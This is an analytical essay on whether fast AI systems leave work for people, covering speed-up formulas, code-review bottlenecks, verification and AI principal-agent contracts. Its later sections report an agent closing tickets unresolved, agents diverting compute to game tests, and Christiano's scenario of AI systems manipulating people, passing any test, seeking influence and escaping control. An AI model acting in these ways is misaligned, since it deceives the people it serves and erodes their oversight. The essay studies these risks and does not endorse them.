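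History is also a limited guide to what would happen if AI could do every kind of work, because such AI could do any new jobs too. Tawil notes that 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. He also describes the hand-weavers of the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment fell sharply as mechanical looms spread. There was other work for the weavers' children because looms could only weave.

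### What would settle the point

The most useful evidence would come from occupations where AI is already better and cheaper than people. Researchers could have buyers compare unlabeled human and machine work, to check that the machine's is at least as good, and then track prices and pay for several years. If buyers kept paying more for the human work after learning the result, they would be paying extra because a person did it. If they switched to AI as soon as a contract or licensing rule expired, the contract or rule would only have delayed the human worker's replacement.

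Pay alone could be misleading, however. A translator whose rates collapse can look for other work, and those who stay may be the ones with the best clients. As long as other jobs exist, an occupation can shrink a great deal while its average pay holds steady. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find something like this among young workers, whose employment has changed while base pay has not. Researchers would therefore also need to track what people who leave an occupation earn in their next jobs. If most of them found work at similar pay, machines would still be replacing people only in particular tasks. If their pay fell in one occupation after another as AI got cheaper, Tabarrok's case that people differ from horses would be in doubt.

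The spending of very rich households could show how much demand for human work there would be in an automated economy. These households can already afford almost any machine-made product, so researchers could track whether they spend a growing or shrinking share of their income on tutors, carers, performers and other people whose work a machine could do just as well. To learn whether people can live on jobs they do for AI agents, researchers would need data on completed payments and hours worked, not just the number of people who sign up.

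## Whether the difference in speed makes people too costly to involve

The wage models of Restrepo, Barnett and Trammell measure work per hour, so one AI system running at a hundred times human speed counts the same as a hundred systems running at human speed. The models leave out the time people spend waiting for each other, which is part of most real jobs. If a person has to approve a task halfway through, a faster system doesn't shorten the wait for her answer.

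### What a human step does to a fast process

Suppose the analyst spends forty hours on a market report, four of them checking the figures. She keeps doing the checking, and an AI system does the other thirty-six hours of work a hundred times as fast, in 22 minutes. The report now takes 4 hours and 22 minutes, and her checking accounts for 92% of that.

The general formula is:

total speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

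Here *h* is the share of the original time that the human step took, and *s* is how many times faster the AI system does the rest. This is Amdahl's law again, with a faster worker instead of more copies. With *h* = 10% and *s* = 100, the process runs about 9 times faster than it originally did. If the system did the checking too, the process would run 100 times faster than it originally did, and the report would take 24 minutes.

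| Human share of the original time | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

A firm that leaves 10% of a job to people gains almost nothing when its AI system goes from 100 to 1,000 times human speed, while a rival that leaves nothing to people becomes ten times faster. The disadvantage of involving people therefore grows as machines speed up. These figures assume that people are always available. A report that is ready for checking at six on Friday evening may wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning, before anyone opens it.

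But waiting for a person to check a report doesn't have to reduce the number of reports, because the system can write the next one in the meantime. In a forty-hour week, one copy of the system could write about 110 reports, and one person could check ten. A firm with eleven checkers could sell all of them, and each customer would wait a few hours. If the system were faster, the firm would have more reports for people to check.

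Delay does more harm when each step depends on the one before. In the earlier example of a faulty machine that needs 1,000 tests in sequence, the total time depends mostly on how often the process has to stop for a person. A copy working at 100 times human speed needs ten hours for the tests. If a person took five minutes to approve each test, her approvals would add 83 hours. If she approved the plan once every hundred tests, they would add 50 minutes.

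People can also make their decisions in advance. *Where AI Provides Value* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares faster than any person could, as a fundamentally different kind of trading with its own strategies and risks. Nobody approves each order, but people still choose the strategies and set the limits on losses. The paper adds that AI's speed is useful only where slowness is a bottleneck. For example, an afternoon's delay hardly matters for a yearly market survey.

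### When a firm would keep the step

A firm should keep a human check if the errors it prevents would cost more than the checker's pay and the delay together. Suppose a serious error in a report costs the firm $50,000, and the analyst catches one such error in every 50 reports. Her check saves an average of $1,000 per report. If she is paid $400 for the four hours each check takes, the check is worth keeping as long as the delay costs less than $600, or $150 an hour. The firm would keep it for the yearly survey but might drop it for a bid due at noon.

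Suppose a better AI system makes that error only once in 200 reports. The check now saves $250 and costs $400, so the firm should drop it even if nobody minds waiting. Firms therefore have two reasons to remove people from a process, speed and accuracy, and accuracy may turn out to matter more.

Competition makes the delay more expensive. If a rival delivers in 24 minutes and customers care about speed, a company that takes four hours also loses revenue from the customers who leave. They may leave even if the rival's reports are worse, because lateness is obvious immediately, while errors often take months to show up.

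### What it costs to use human help

Smith's argument that people will keep good jobs assumes that hiring them takes no effort. Steve Newman, who blogs about AI, disputes that assumption in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*. He writes that an AI system could often finish a job in less time than it would take to explain it to a person, even before counting the time needed to find the person and agree on a price.

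The clerical example shows how this could happen. An hour of the person's filing saved a tenth of an AI hour. If the AI system becomes 100 times faster, it can process 5,000 files an hour, and her five files save only a thousandth of an AI hour, or 3.6 seconds. Suppose that briefing her and checking her files takes a hundredth of an AI hour, or 36 seconds. For every hour she works, her employer then loses 32.4 seconds of AI time, enough for 90 designs, so nobody would hire her even if she worked for nothing.

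A reader answered Newman with a version of Smith's argument. The reader said AI systems would be so busy with fusion research and curing diseases that their time would be enormously expensive, and employers would put up with the trouble of using people. But briefing the human worker also takes AI time. If an hour of AI time costs $200, her work saves 20 cents and the briefing costs $2. At $20,000 an hour, her work saves $20 and the briefing costs $200. As long as the overhead consists of AI time, using her loses money however expensive that time is.

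However, the example assumes that the AI system became faster at everything except briefing and checking. A system that processes files a hundred times faster would presumably also write instructions and check her work a hundred times faster:

| Per hour of the person's work | AI time saved | AI time spent on briefing and checking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 360 seconds | 36 seconds | 324 seconds |
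| 100 times faster, except at briefing and checking | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds | −32.4 seconds |
| 100 times faster at everything | 3.6 seconds | 0.36 seconds | 3.24 seconds |

In the last row the trade saves time overall again, and briefing takes a tenth of the time saved, as it did at first. While she works, the hardware's operator can store the half-finished job and run something else. One briefing can also cover a whole week. In the middle row, spreading the 36 seconds of briefing over forty hours of filing reduces it to 0.9 seconds an hour, which is less than the 3.6 seconds she saves in each of those hours.

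So the outcome depends on the costs that don't shrink as the AI system speeds up:

gain per hour of human work = 0.09/s − c

Here *s* is the AI system's speed relative to its original speed, and *c* is the sum of those remaining costs, measured in AI hours. At the original speed, the trade is worthwhile as long as *c* is no more than 324 seconds of AI time. At 100 times that speed, the limit is 3.24 seconds, which is worth 18 cents at $200 an AI hour. A desk, a login or five minutes of a human manager's time would cost more than that.

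Smith's reply works better against these costs, because they are mostly in dollars. If the price of an hour of AI time rose a hundredfold along with the AI's speed, the 3.24 seconds would be worth $18, which could easily cover the desk. But if the price stayed the same or fell, as the price of computing has tended to, even small fixed costs would make her unemployable.

### Wasted materials and short careers

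Newman also objects that most jobs use some valuable input, and he expects AI systems to get better results from it than people would. He wouldn't want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and he doubts that anyone would let a person drive a delivery van if AI systems drove more safely. The reader replied that human work would be worse but much cheaper. A lower price may make up for a worse haircut, which needs little besides a chair and scissors, but not for worse surgery, because the patient is worth far more than the surgeon's time.

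Slowness also wastes inputs. Suppose an excavator rents for $100 an hour, and a person needs three hours to dig a trench that an AI system could dig in one. She adds $200 in rent, so an employer would lose money on her even if her labour were free. In the equation above, the rent is part of *c*. This objection is harder to answer than the one about briefing, because faster AI doesn't make the excavator cheaper.

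But an excavator can't dig a hundred times as fast, no matter how quickly its driver thinks. In work with heavy equipment, people might therefore be only somewhat slower than AI systems.

Newman also doubts that people could adapt quickly enough. If it takes two years to train for a task and people keep their comparative advantage in it for only one, nobody earns back the cost of the training. Smith mentions this risk, but Newman complains that it doesn't affect Smith's conclusion. A faster AI economy would probably make the problem worse, because new products and methods would arrive sooner but people would learn no faster. Jobs that need little training, such as keeping someone company, would be affected least.

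Newman's last objection is that AI systems might make better use of the energy and land that people depend on. Smith expects governments to prevent this. Newman replies that politics, rather than comparative advantage, is then protecting people.

### Trading with ants

People who expect AI systems to have no use for humans sometimes point out that we don't trade with ants, usually meaning that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything to offer. Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, keep other insects off crops, or carry glue to a crack in a wall.

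Ants would also be cheap. Katja Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar, and she allows $5 to attract them away from foraging. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it strips a 1.5-kilogram marsupial in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, more than the 50 grams or so of crumbs that Grace guesses fall on the floor of a small cafeteria.

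In her view, what prevents the trade is the lack of a shared language. People have no way to explain a job to ants or to promise them a reward, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes earlier. Even very simple communication would be enough for some trades. If ants could understand that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. AI systems can already talk to people, so this barrier wouldn't stop them from trading with us.

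Grace admits that people may be in a worse position to trade with AI systems than ants are to trade with humans, because ants can do things that humans can't, while AI systems may eventually be able to do everything that people do. She therefore shows that a large gap in power and intelligence doesn't by itself rule out trade, but not that people would have much to sell.

Slowness could be a barrier of the same kind if it made conversation impractical. If a person takes an hour to reply, a system at 100 times human speed could meanwhile do work that would take her 100 hours, or about four days without a break. At 1,000 times human speed, it could do six weeks' worth. People do business by post with delays like these. Merchants who once waited months for letters from India managed by giving their agents general instructions and ordering goods that would still be worth having when they arrived.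 Slow replies rule out some trades and make others less valuable, but they are a smaller barrier than ants' inability to reply at all.

Prices in London and Calcutta changed at about the same pace, which gave the merchants an advantage that people dealing with much faster AI systems might lack. If an AI economy changed a hundred times faster than today's, an offer could be out of date before a person had finished reading it.

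### Slow motion and physical limits

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch uses a more extreme comparison. He shows people slow-motion film of passengers barely moving as they wait on a station platform, then asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world making decisions ten million times faster than people can, while humans stand around like plants or rocks. He has tried the argument on about 30 people and showed the film to roughly half of them. He found that those who saw it spent longer thinking of ways that things could go wrong for humanity.

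Critch is writing about the danger of AI, but the comparison also applies to employment, because an AI would be unlikely to hire people to answer questions if they seemed as slow as plants. An AI running at ten million times human speed would wait the equivalent of 1,100 years for a reply that took a person an hour. But Erdil rejected that figure, which is based on clock rates. At a hundred times human speed, people would seem slow but could still keep up a correspondence. The film is closer to the realistic case. One viewer calculated from the frame rates that it slows the passengers by a factor of only about 26.

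Other people objected that an AI that thinks 100 times faster can't necessarily act 100 times faster. Moving a robot arm at 100 times the speed takes 10,000 times the kinetic energy, and existing machines would break. Faster supervision also doesn't make cells divide or concrete harden any sooner.

We can add this to the formula. Suppose a person's step took 10% of the original time and an AI system does all the other thinking a hundred times faster, but some of the time went into physical processes that nobody can speed up:

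| Physical share of the original time | Speed-up with the human step | Speed-up without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 100 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 |

If physical steps take up half the time, removing the person makes the process only about 20% faster. The person may not delay it at all if they can do their part during a physical step, such as while concrete hardens. Human slowness matters most in purely digital work, such as software or finance, and much less in construction, farming or drug trials.

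Critch's defenders replied that even where physical limits exist, a group that didn't have to wait for people would have an advantage. One of them compared the slower side to a firm that can work only four days a year while its competitor works every day. The comparison is about right for decisions if AI systems make them a hundred times as fast as people, but both firms would still have to wait just as long for concrete to set.

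### What has happened to code review

Software is a good place to look for evidence because it involves few physical delays and AI systems already write much of it. Programmers usually submit changes as *pull requests*, which a colleague reads before adding them to the main program. AI has made writing these changes much faster, so people's part in the process is now to read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records on 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached this target in the tenth month, when the average had risen from about 21 to 44 pull requests per active developer per month. The paper also compares each developer's output before and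 after taking up AI tools, using developers whose AI use hadn't changed to account for changes that affected everyone. Its main estimate is that AI accounts for a rise of about 46%.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more people writing code, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these figures to a company that used to handle 100 pull requests and now handles 310:

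| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | about 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39 | about 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, both with and without comments, though much of the extra review consisted of approving changes without comment. Meanwhile, the amount of code that nobody read grew about ninefold. He and colleagues write that the company kept up by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster. The speed-up formula predicts that firms will be tempted to do this.

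It is less clear whether the company was right to do it. The share of changes it later had to undo stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But the researchers had no data on defects, service failures or how hard the code would be to maintain, which are the problems a careful reader is supposed to prevent. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it, so other companies' results may differ.

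In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied a much larger group, more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes, or commits, by 40%. Adding AI agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the 180% increase in commits came with increases of only 50% in the number of projects and 30% in the releases that users receive.

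They attribute this to human bottlenecks. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. In the example based on Trammell and Korinek's formula, wages fell only when this elasticity was above 20. At 0.25, far below that threshold, more AI makes human effort considerably more valuable. But this estimate is for the tools of the past few years, which couldn't yet do everything that goes into a release.

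As a rough illustration, we can put these results into the speed-up formula. If writing code became 2.8 times as fast and releasing it 1.3 times as fast, about 64% of the original time must have stayed at human pace. Releases could then never rise by more than about 56%, however fast the AI became. Some of the gap may have another cause, though, because commits are easy to produce and many of the new ones may not have been worth releasing.

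Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Developers can't increase total use by removing a reviewer, because people have limited time to use apps. Customers' attention also limits a fast economy when those customers are human.

### Whether people can keep up by using AI

AI may speed up the human step. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments that they then edited or checked, and a quarter used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. If such help made the checking in the first example three times faster, the whole report would take about an hour and 42 minutes, and the total speed-up would rise from 9 times to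 nearly 24 times.

People may approve things without understanding them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that people in leading open-source AI projects were producing more code and writing fewer review comments per line. Comment rates were far lower for accounts that run many automated agents. The paper quotes Anthropic's prediction that "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development" if its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. It also cites randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average.

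Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to add a human step that nobody can rush. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research or code, and the people responsible would have to explain it without AI assistance, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and a team that kept failing would lose its permission to release anything. Since auditors would examine only a sample, most work wouldn't have to wait. If an audit took 40 hours but covered only one project in a hundred, it would add an average of 24 minutes per project.

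The proposal also shows why a company might not do this voluntarily. The audit takes up the time of the company's researchers, while many of the benefits go to outsiders who would suffer if an AI system went wrong.

### Checking as the work left for people

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu think that checking AI systems' work could become people's main economic role. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, they argue that more compute and data keep reducing the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying that the task was done properly falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience. AI systems can therefore do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

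In their model, machine work counts towards useful output only if someone can verify it:

useful measurable work = human work + verifiable share × machine work

Suppose AI agents do 1,000 hours' worth of work a week and people can verify half of it, which adds 500 useful hours. If the agents become ten times as fast and people can't verify any more than before, people can check only 5% of the work, and the agents still add 500 useful hours. The other 9,500 hours of work may look fine but be wrong. Catalini and his co-authors call the resulting damage a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the firm that uses unchecked agents keeps the profits while others bear much of the risk.

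They disagree with Restrepo and conclude that people's work would still matter to the economy. An experienced doctor or engineer who could tell good machine work from bad would become more valuable as machines produced more work. Someone with the money and legal standing to guarantee the result and pay if it failed would also become more valuable, and wouldn't need to be fast.

But Catalini and his co-authors call these roles "precarious", for three reasons. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and firms are giving that work to machines, so fewer juniors will learn enough to do the checking. They cite an earlier version of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues as a sign that this has begun, though it isn't clear how much of the fall in young people's employment is due to AI. Experts also help train their replacements whenever they write down how they judge work,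 because AI developers can use what they write as training data. And once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer turns her judgement into an automatic test, machines can do it too. They describe the human advantage in flexible judgement as a "retreating" frontier.

The paper argues that having AI systems check each other creates false confidence, because systems trained on similar data tend to miss the same errors. This is a real problem, but it probably doesn't justify a permanent role for people. Human experts who studied the same textbooks also share blind spots. A firm can use systems from different developers, or have a system run experiments whose results don't depend on anyone's opinion. If such checks eventually caught more errors than people did, human verification would mostly add delay, unless the law still required a person to take responsibility.

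A shortage of checking does not guarantee many jobs either. Firms may respond by paying checkers more, but they can also check a smaller share of the work, as the software company did.

### What would settle the point

The most useful test would be for a single company to choose at random which low-risk changes skip human review. Comparing firms that drop review with firms that keep it would be less reliable, because the firms may differ in other ways, such as the quality of their engineers. Researchers could follow both groups of changes for a year or more, measuring output and adding up the cost of defects, security breaches, service failures and repairs. Human review would be too expensive for that kind of work only if the unreviewed changes did better after all these costs.

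Companies could also plant known errors in code, contracts or medical reports and compare how many human and AI reviewers find, separately and together. If Catalini and his co-authors are right, people will keep finding errors that AI reviewers miss. Their case for human verification would weaken if the number of errors found only by people fell towards zero with each new generation of models. Pay data would also help test their argument, because if checking is the scarce input, experienced reviewers' pay should rise faster than that of the people whose work they check.

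To find out how much people's slowness itself matters, a firm could also record what share of each job's total time is spent waiting for a person, and whether customers pay more when it shortens the wait. A second measurement would be how much AI time goes into briefing people and checking their work for each hour they work. If that overhead fell as fast as the value of the time people save, faster AI would not by itself make people too costly to involve.

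## Whether a much faster system would keep working for a human employer

The analyst may no longer be able to sell her reports, but she could still hire an AI system to write them. This helps her only if the system does what she asks. Whether a far faster and more capable system would do so depends on who owns it and what goals it has, if any.

### A tool, a contractor and a system with aims of its own

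Most AI systems today are closest to *tools*. People own them and decide what they do and whom they work for. A tool needs no wage and can't resign. Its owner will usually rent it to whoever pays the most, so economists can treat it like any other machine.

Owning a system doesn't guarantee that it does what the owner wants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve support tickets quickly and closes them unresolved. Firms often handle this problem with human managers by tying their pay to results, but a bonus has no effect on a system that isn't motivated by money. The owner can still monitor the system and limit what it can do. Giving it wider permissions reduces the monitoring work, but more can go wrong.

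The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that AI agents often cause problems because they are incompetent rather than disloyal. A customer service agent that gives wrong information about a company's policies may have met a situation its training didn't cover, which better incentives wouldn't fix.

Pay matters to the company that runs the system, so the ordinary economics of delegation fits that company well, even if its model has no interests. For example, *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that a seller who charges per token gains from long-winded answers and needless reasoning, and from secretly using a cheaper model.

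A *contractor* is a system that wants pay and can leave. Contract theory fits it best, because economists developed the theory for people with the same two traits.

A system might also have aims that no amount of pay would satisfy. It would work for the analyst only while this served its aims better than anything else it could do, and if it were strong enough, taking property might serve them better than trading. People would then have to rely less on pay and more on knowing how to detect and limit what the system does.

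### The two conditions of a contract

A contract between an employer (the principal) and a contractor (the agent) must meet two conditions. The agent must gain at least as much from accepting it as from its *outside option*, the best it could get by leaving the principal. The agent must also gain at least as much from working as from pretending to work, because the principal often can't tell the difference. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes this second problem, called moral hazard in economics, as an agent working less hard on the principal's project than it would on a project of its own.

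Suppose the analyst hires a contractor system to write a report. Careful work costs the system $100, perhaps in rented compute, and raises the chance that the report succeeds from 50% to 90%. She can see whether the report succeeds but not how much care went into it. The system has no savings to pay a fine, so the worst she can do is pay it nothing. Assume for now that the system would get nothing if it turned the job down.

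If she offers a bonus *B* for success, the system will work carefully only if

0.9 × B − 100 ≥ 0.5 × B

The bonus must therefore be at least $250. With a $250 bonus, the system earns $225 on average and has $125 left after its costs. It would have accepted a contract that only covered those costs, so the $125 is an agency rent.

The rent grows when results reveal less about effort. If a careless report succeeds 80% of the time, care adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The bonus must then be $1,000, and the rent is $800. In general,

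bonus = c / (p₁ − p₀)

rent = p₀ × c / (p₁ − p₀)

Here *c* is the cost of effort, *p₁* the chance of success with effort and *p₀* the chance without it.

Rival systems would not compete the rent away by asking for less. A system that offers to work for a bonus of $150 would make $75 on average by being careless and only $35 by being careful, so the analyst should turn the offer down, however many systems make it.

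Fines would remove the rent. If the analyst paid the system $125 for success and fined it $125 for failure, the difference would still be $250, so the system would still work carefully. Its average pay would be $100, equal to its cost. *Providing Certainty* (2026) restates this standard result but also presents a model in which the agent chooses when to invest and can earn a rent even if the principal can fine it. Giving AI systems money to lose would therefore reduce some rents but might not end them all.

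The problem is different for a developer training a tool, who can easily offer a large reward but still has to recognise which behaviour deserves it. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) note in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that rewards for AI agents need not cost money and can be as large as the designer likes. For example, a developer can give a training score of 1,000 as easily as one of 250.

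### Whether speed and ability raise the rent

A more capable system might do careful work at lower cost, which would lower the rent, but its careless work might also become good enough to pass, which would raise the rent.

| | Cost of careful work | Success if careless | Success if careful | Bonus | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | $100 | 50% | 90% | $250 | $125 |
| Careful work gets cheaper | $10 | 50% | 90% | $25 | $12.50 |
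| Careless work gets better | $100 | 80% | 90% | $1,000 | $800 |
| Both of these | $10 | 80% | 90% | $100 | $80 |
| Careful work gets better | $100 | 50% | 99% | $204 | $102 |

Greater ability could therefore raise or lower the rent. The savings from speed are also uncertain. If a system becomes ten times as fast and the price of its time also rises to ten times as much, careful work still costs $100.

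Speed can help the client by giving her more results to judge. If she paid a $250 bonus for each of ten reports, the system would earn a rent of $1,250. She could instead pay one bonus of about $2,876 only if all ten succeed. A system that was careless every time would have less than one chance in a thousand of collecting it. A careful system would collect it about 35% of the time, for an average of $1,003, which leaves a rent of about $3 for all ten reports.

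A client learns much more from ten reports than from one only if the reports succeed or fail independently. Copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so a single hidden flaw could run through all ten. The client also has to find out which reports were right. A forecast of next year's sales takes a year to check, even if the system wrote it in a minute.

Speed also makes agents harder to monitor. Kolt expects monitoring to be costly when they work at superhuman speed and scale. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, add that monitoring becomes impractical once it takes longer than the task. If the analyst catches half of all careless reports and pays nothing for the ones she catches, the rent in the example falls from $125 to $38. If the system then writes a hundred times as many reports and she checks no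 more than before, she catches one careless report in 200, and the rent rises to $124.

So neither speed nor ability makes a contractor expensive to motivate as long as clients can tell good work from bad at a reasonable cost. The contractor becomes expensive to motivate if the difficulty of recognising careless work rises faster than the cost of careful work falls.

### What the system could earn elsewhere

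The price depends on how much the system could make from another client in the same time. If it could make $50, the analyst wouldn't have to pay more, because it already makes $125 from her. If it could make $300, she would have to raise its average pay from $225 to $400.

The best customers for a much faster system may be other fast systems, which can answer it at once and might make more money from an hour of its time than any person could. Human clients would have to match what those systems offer.

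But the analyst can buy just the time the system needs to write one report, rather than its whole day, and that time gets shorter as the system gets faster. At a hundred times human speed, forty hours of work takes 24 minutes. The table shows the report's cost if she pays only for this time, and if the system also sits idle for an hour while she answers a question.

| | Price of an hour | Time for the report | Cost of the report | Cost with an hour's wait |
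|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times human speed | $200 | 24 minutes | $80 | $280 |
| 1,000 times human speed, tenfold price | $2,000 | 2.4 minutes | $80 | $2,080 |
| 1,000 times human speed, hundredfold price | $20,000 | 2.4 minutes | $800 | $20,800 |

If the report is worth $1,000 to her and she doesn't have to pay for waiting, she can afford it in all three rows. An hour would have to cost more than $25,000 to price her out in the third row. If she does have to pay for waiting, she can afford the report only in the first row.

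The argument about small slices therefore holds if the system can take other jobs while people think, and if the price of its time doesn't rise much faster than its speed. What the system could earn elsewhere matters more when a client must reserve it, or when fast systems have far more valuable uses for one another's work than people do. An employer who wants a system to work only for her would have to match everything it could earn from others.

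Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, model two agents, who may be people or AI systems. Each decides how to split its money between buying from the other and its own production. In equilibrium, neither buys from the other unless trade at least doubles what each gets per dollar.

Suppose agent A gets 1 unit of benefit from each dollar it spends on its own production and 1.5 units from each dollar it spends on agent B's, and B spends all its money with A. If A spends only on its own production, it ends up with all the money and gets 1 unit per period for each dollar in the economy. If A spends everything with B, the money is always split equally between them, so A gets only half of 1.5, or 0.75 units. Buying from B is worthwhile for A only if B's product gives at least 2 units per dollar.

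Cai and colleagues also find equilibria with three or more agents in which much more powerful agents contribute nothing to less capable ones. The doubling rule depends heavily on their assumptions that the total amount of money is fixed, that each agent always splits its money the same way, and that money that goes to the other side comes back only if the other side buys something. People who live on rents or dividends have another source of money, so the model is a better guide to people without assets, who could buy from fast systems only as long as those systems bought from them.

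### When a system has aims of its own

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, has studied an agent that cares about its employer's success but not only about that. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, imagines firms that hand compute to AI agents. Each agent values the firm's profit and also a score on an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem that the test was meant to measure. It moves compute to the unauthorised task until one more unit would add as much in score as it costs in expected profit:

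diverted compute = ψ / (expected profit from one more unit of useful work) − b₀

Here *ψ* measures how much the agent values the score, and *b₀* affects how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. If *ψ* is 100, *b₀* is 1 and a unit of useful work brings in $10, the agent diverts 9 units. If that unit brings in $20, the agent diverts only 4.

In Pinter's model, markets somewhat limit how much compute AI agents divert, partly by lowering people's wages. When many agents divert compute, workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, so the agents divert less.

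Diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would destroy part of everyone's output, and this weakens the discipline. If the risk cuts expected profit from $10 to $8 but does not reduce the agent's score, the agent diverts 11.5 units instead of 9. The economy can then have two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion. He calls this exercise exploratory, and it is not evidence of how agents behave.

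An agent that didn't value profit at all would divert everything, whatever the price. Its owner would have to restrain it or replace it.

People can also influence which systems there are to hire. Caplan expects employers to copy the most docile workers, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) works out when such selection would favour systems that serve people at some cost to their own spread. Selection favours full service if

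(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

*B* is the benefit people give in return for service, *c* is what a system gives up to serve them, and *s* measures how well they direct the benefit to the systems that earned it. If *s* is one half, people can't tell which systems served them, so helpful and self-directed systems receive the same and selection never favours service, however generous people are. If *B* is 10 and *c* is 4, *s* has to be at least 0.7 for helpful systems to do as well as self-directed ones.

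### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that people could tell whether a much faster system was still working for them. In his scenario, AI systems get very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints, while what people want is harder to measure. Companies learn to manipulate their customers. Police forces reduce complaints by giving people a false sense of security. Advisers persuade well-meaning investors that they have done good. People get richer for a while but gradually lose the ability to steer society.

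Christiano also describes a more dangerous possibility, in which some systems seek influence because it helps with almost any goal, and learn to pass whatever test people set. People could then suddenly lose control when many of these systems fail at once. For example, an automated company "may just take the money and run".

Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's scenario is about agents failing their principals, and that the large literature on such failures doesn't support it. He finds it plausible that losses grow in proportion to activity. If AI agents doubled the value people get from delegating, the agents' rents and the value lost would roughly double too, and people would still be better off. Christiano's scenario seems to him to require losses so large that people end up worse off than without the agents.

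Hanson writes that the literature identifies things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, and agents who are unusual or can easily coordinate with each other, but that intelligence is not among them. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as smart as an agent can be, and still find modest rents. The formula above fits this view, since it contains the cost of effort and two probabilities but no direct measure of intelligence.

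Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs advisers to manage a fortune or kingdom. He suspects that the child would be better off on average with smarter advisers.

Christiano answered that the child is worse off when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to leave more decisions to advisers and can no longer follow what they are doing. The kingdom might prosper while its ruler becomes a figurehead. A client can therefore lose control even if no single adviser cheats very much, though this doesn't refute Hanson's point about wealth.

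Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents. He said that ordinary rents would be enough, because AI systems could save what they earn and their share of influence would grow until it exceeded people's. Most of the harm would come later, from what the systems did with that influence. Models of contracts don't cover that harm, and employers couldn't predict it from the size of the rents.

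Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing research neither supports nor refutes Christiano. The models describe very specific situations, and small changes in their assumptions can change the results. Most also assume that courts will enforce any contract. Carlier and Davidson think this assumption is reasonable while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing, but not if the agents can overpower the courts. They add that people would stop using agents whose contracts they couldn't enforce. One reader found this claim plausible but far from certain. Clients may notice the problem late, especially if the agents are good at appearing reliable.

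### When the principal understands less than the agent

Christiano pointed out that the standard principal-agent models assume both the principal and the agent are perfectly rational. A perfectly rational principal never loses by delegating, on average, because she can foresee the result and refuse. He argued that a principal who can't work out what her agent can is in much the same position as one who lacks information, so a wider gap in ability should cause bigger losses.

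Hanson replied that only certain kinds of information cause trouble, mainly information about the agent's ability and effort, and that smarter people don't seem to make worse agents. He also said that existing models with limited principals and fully rational agents show no huge rents. A reader searched for such models, found none, and asked him for references. Carlier and Davidson also searched, with help from contract theorists, and found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent.

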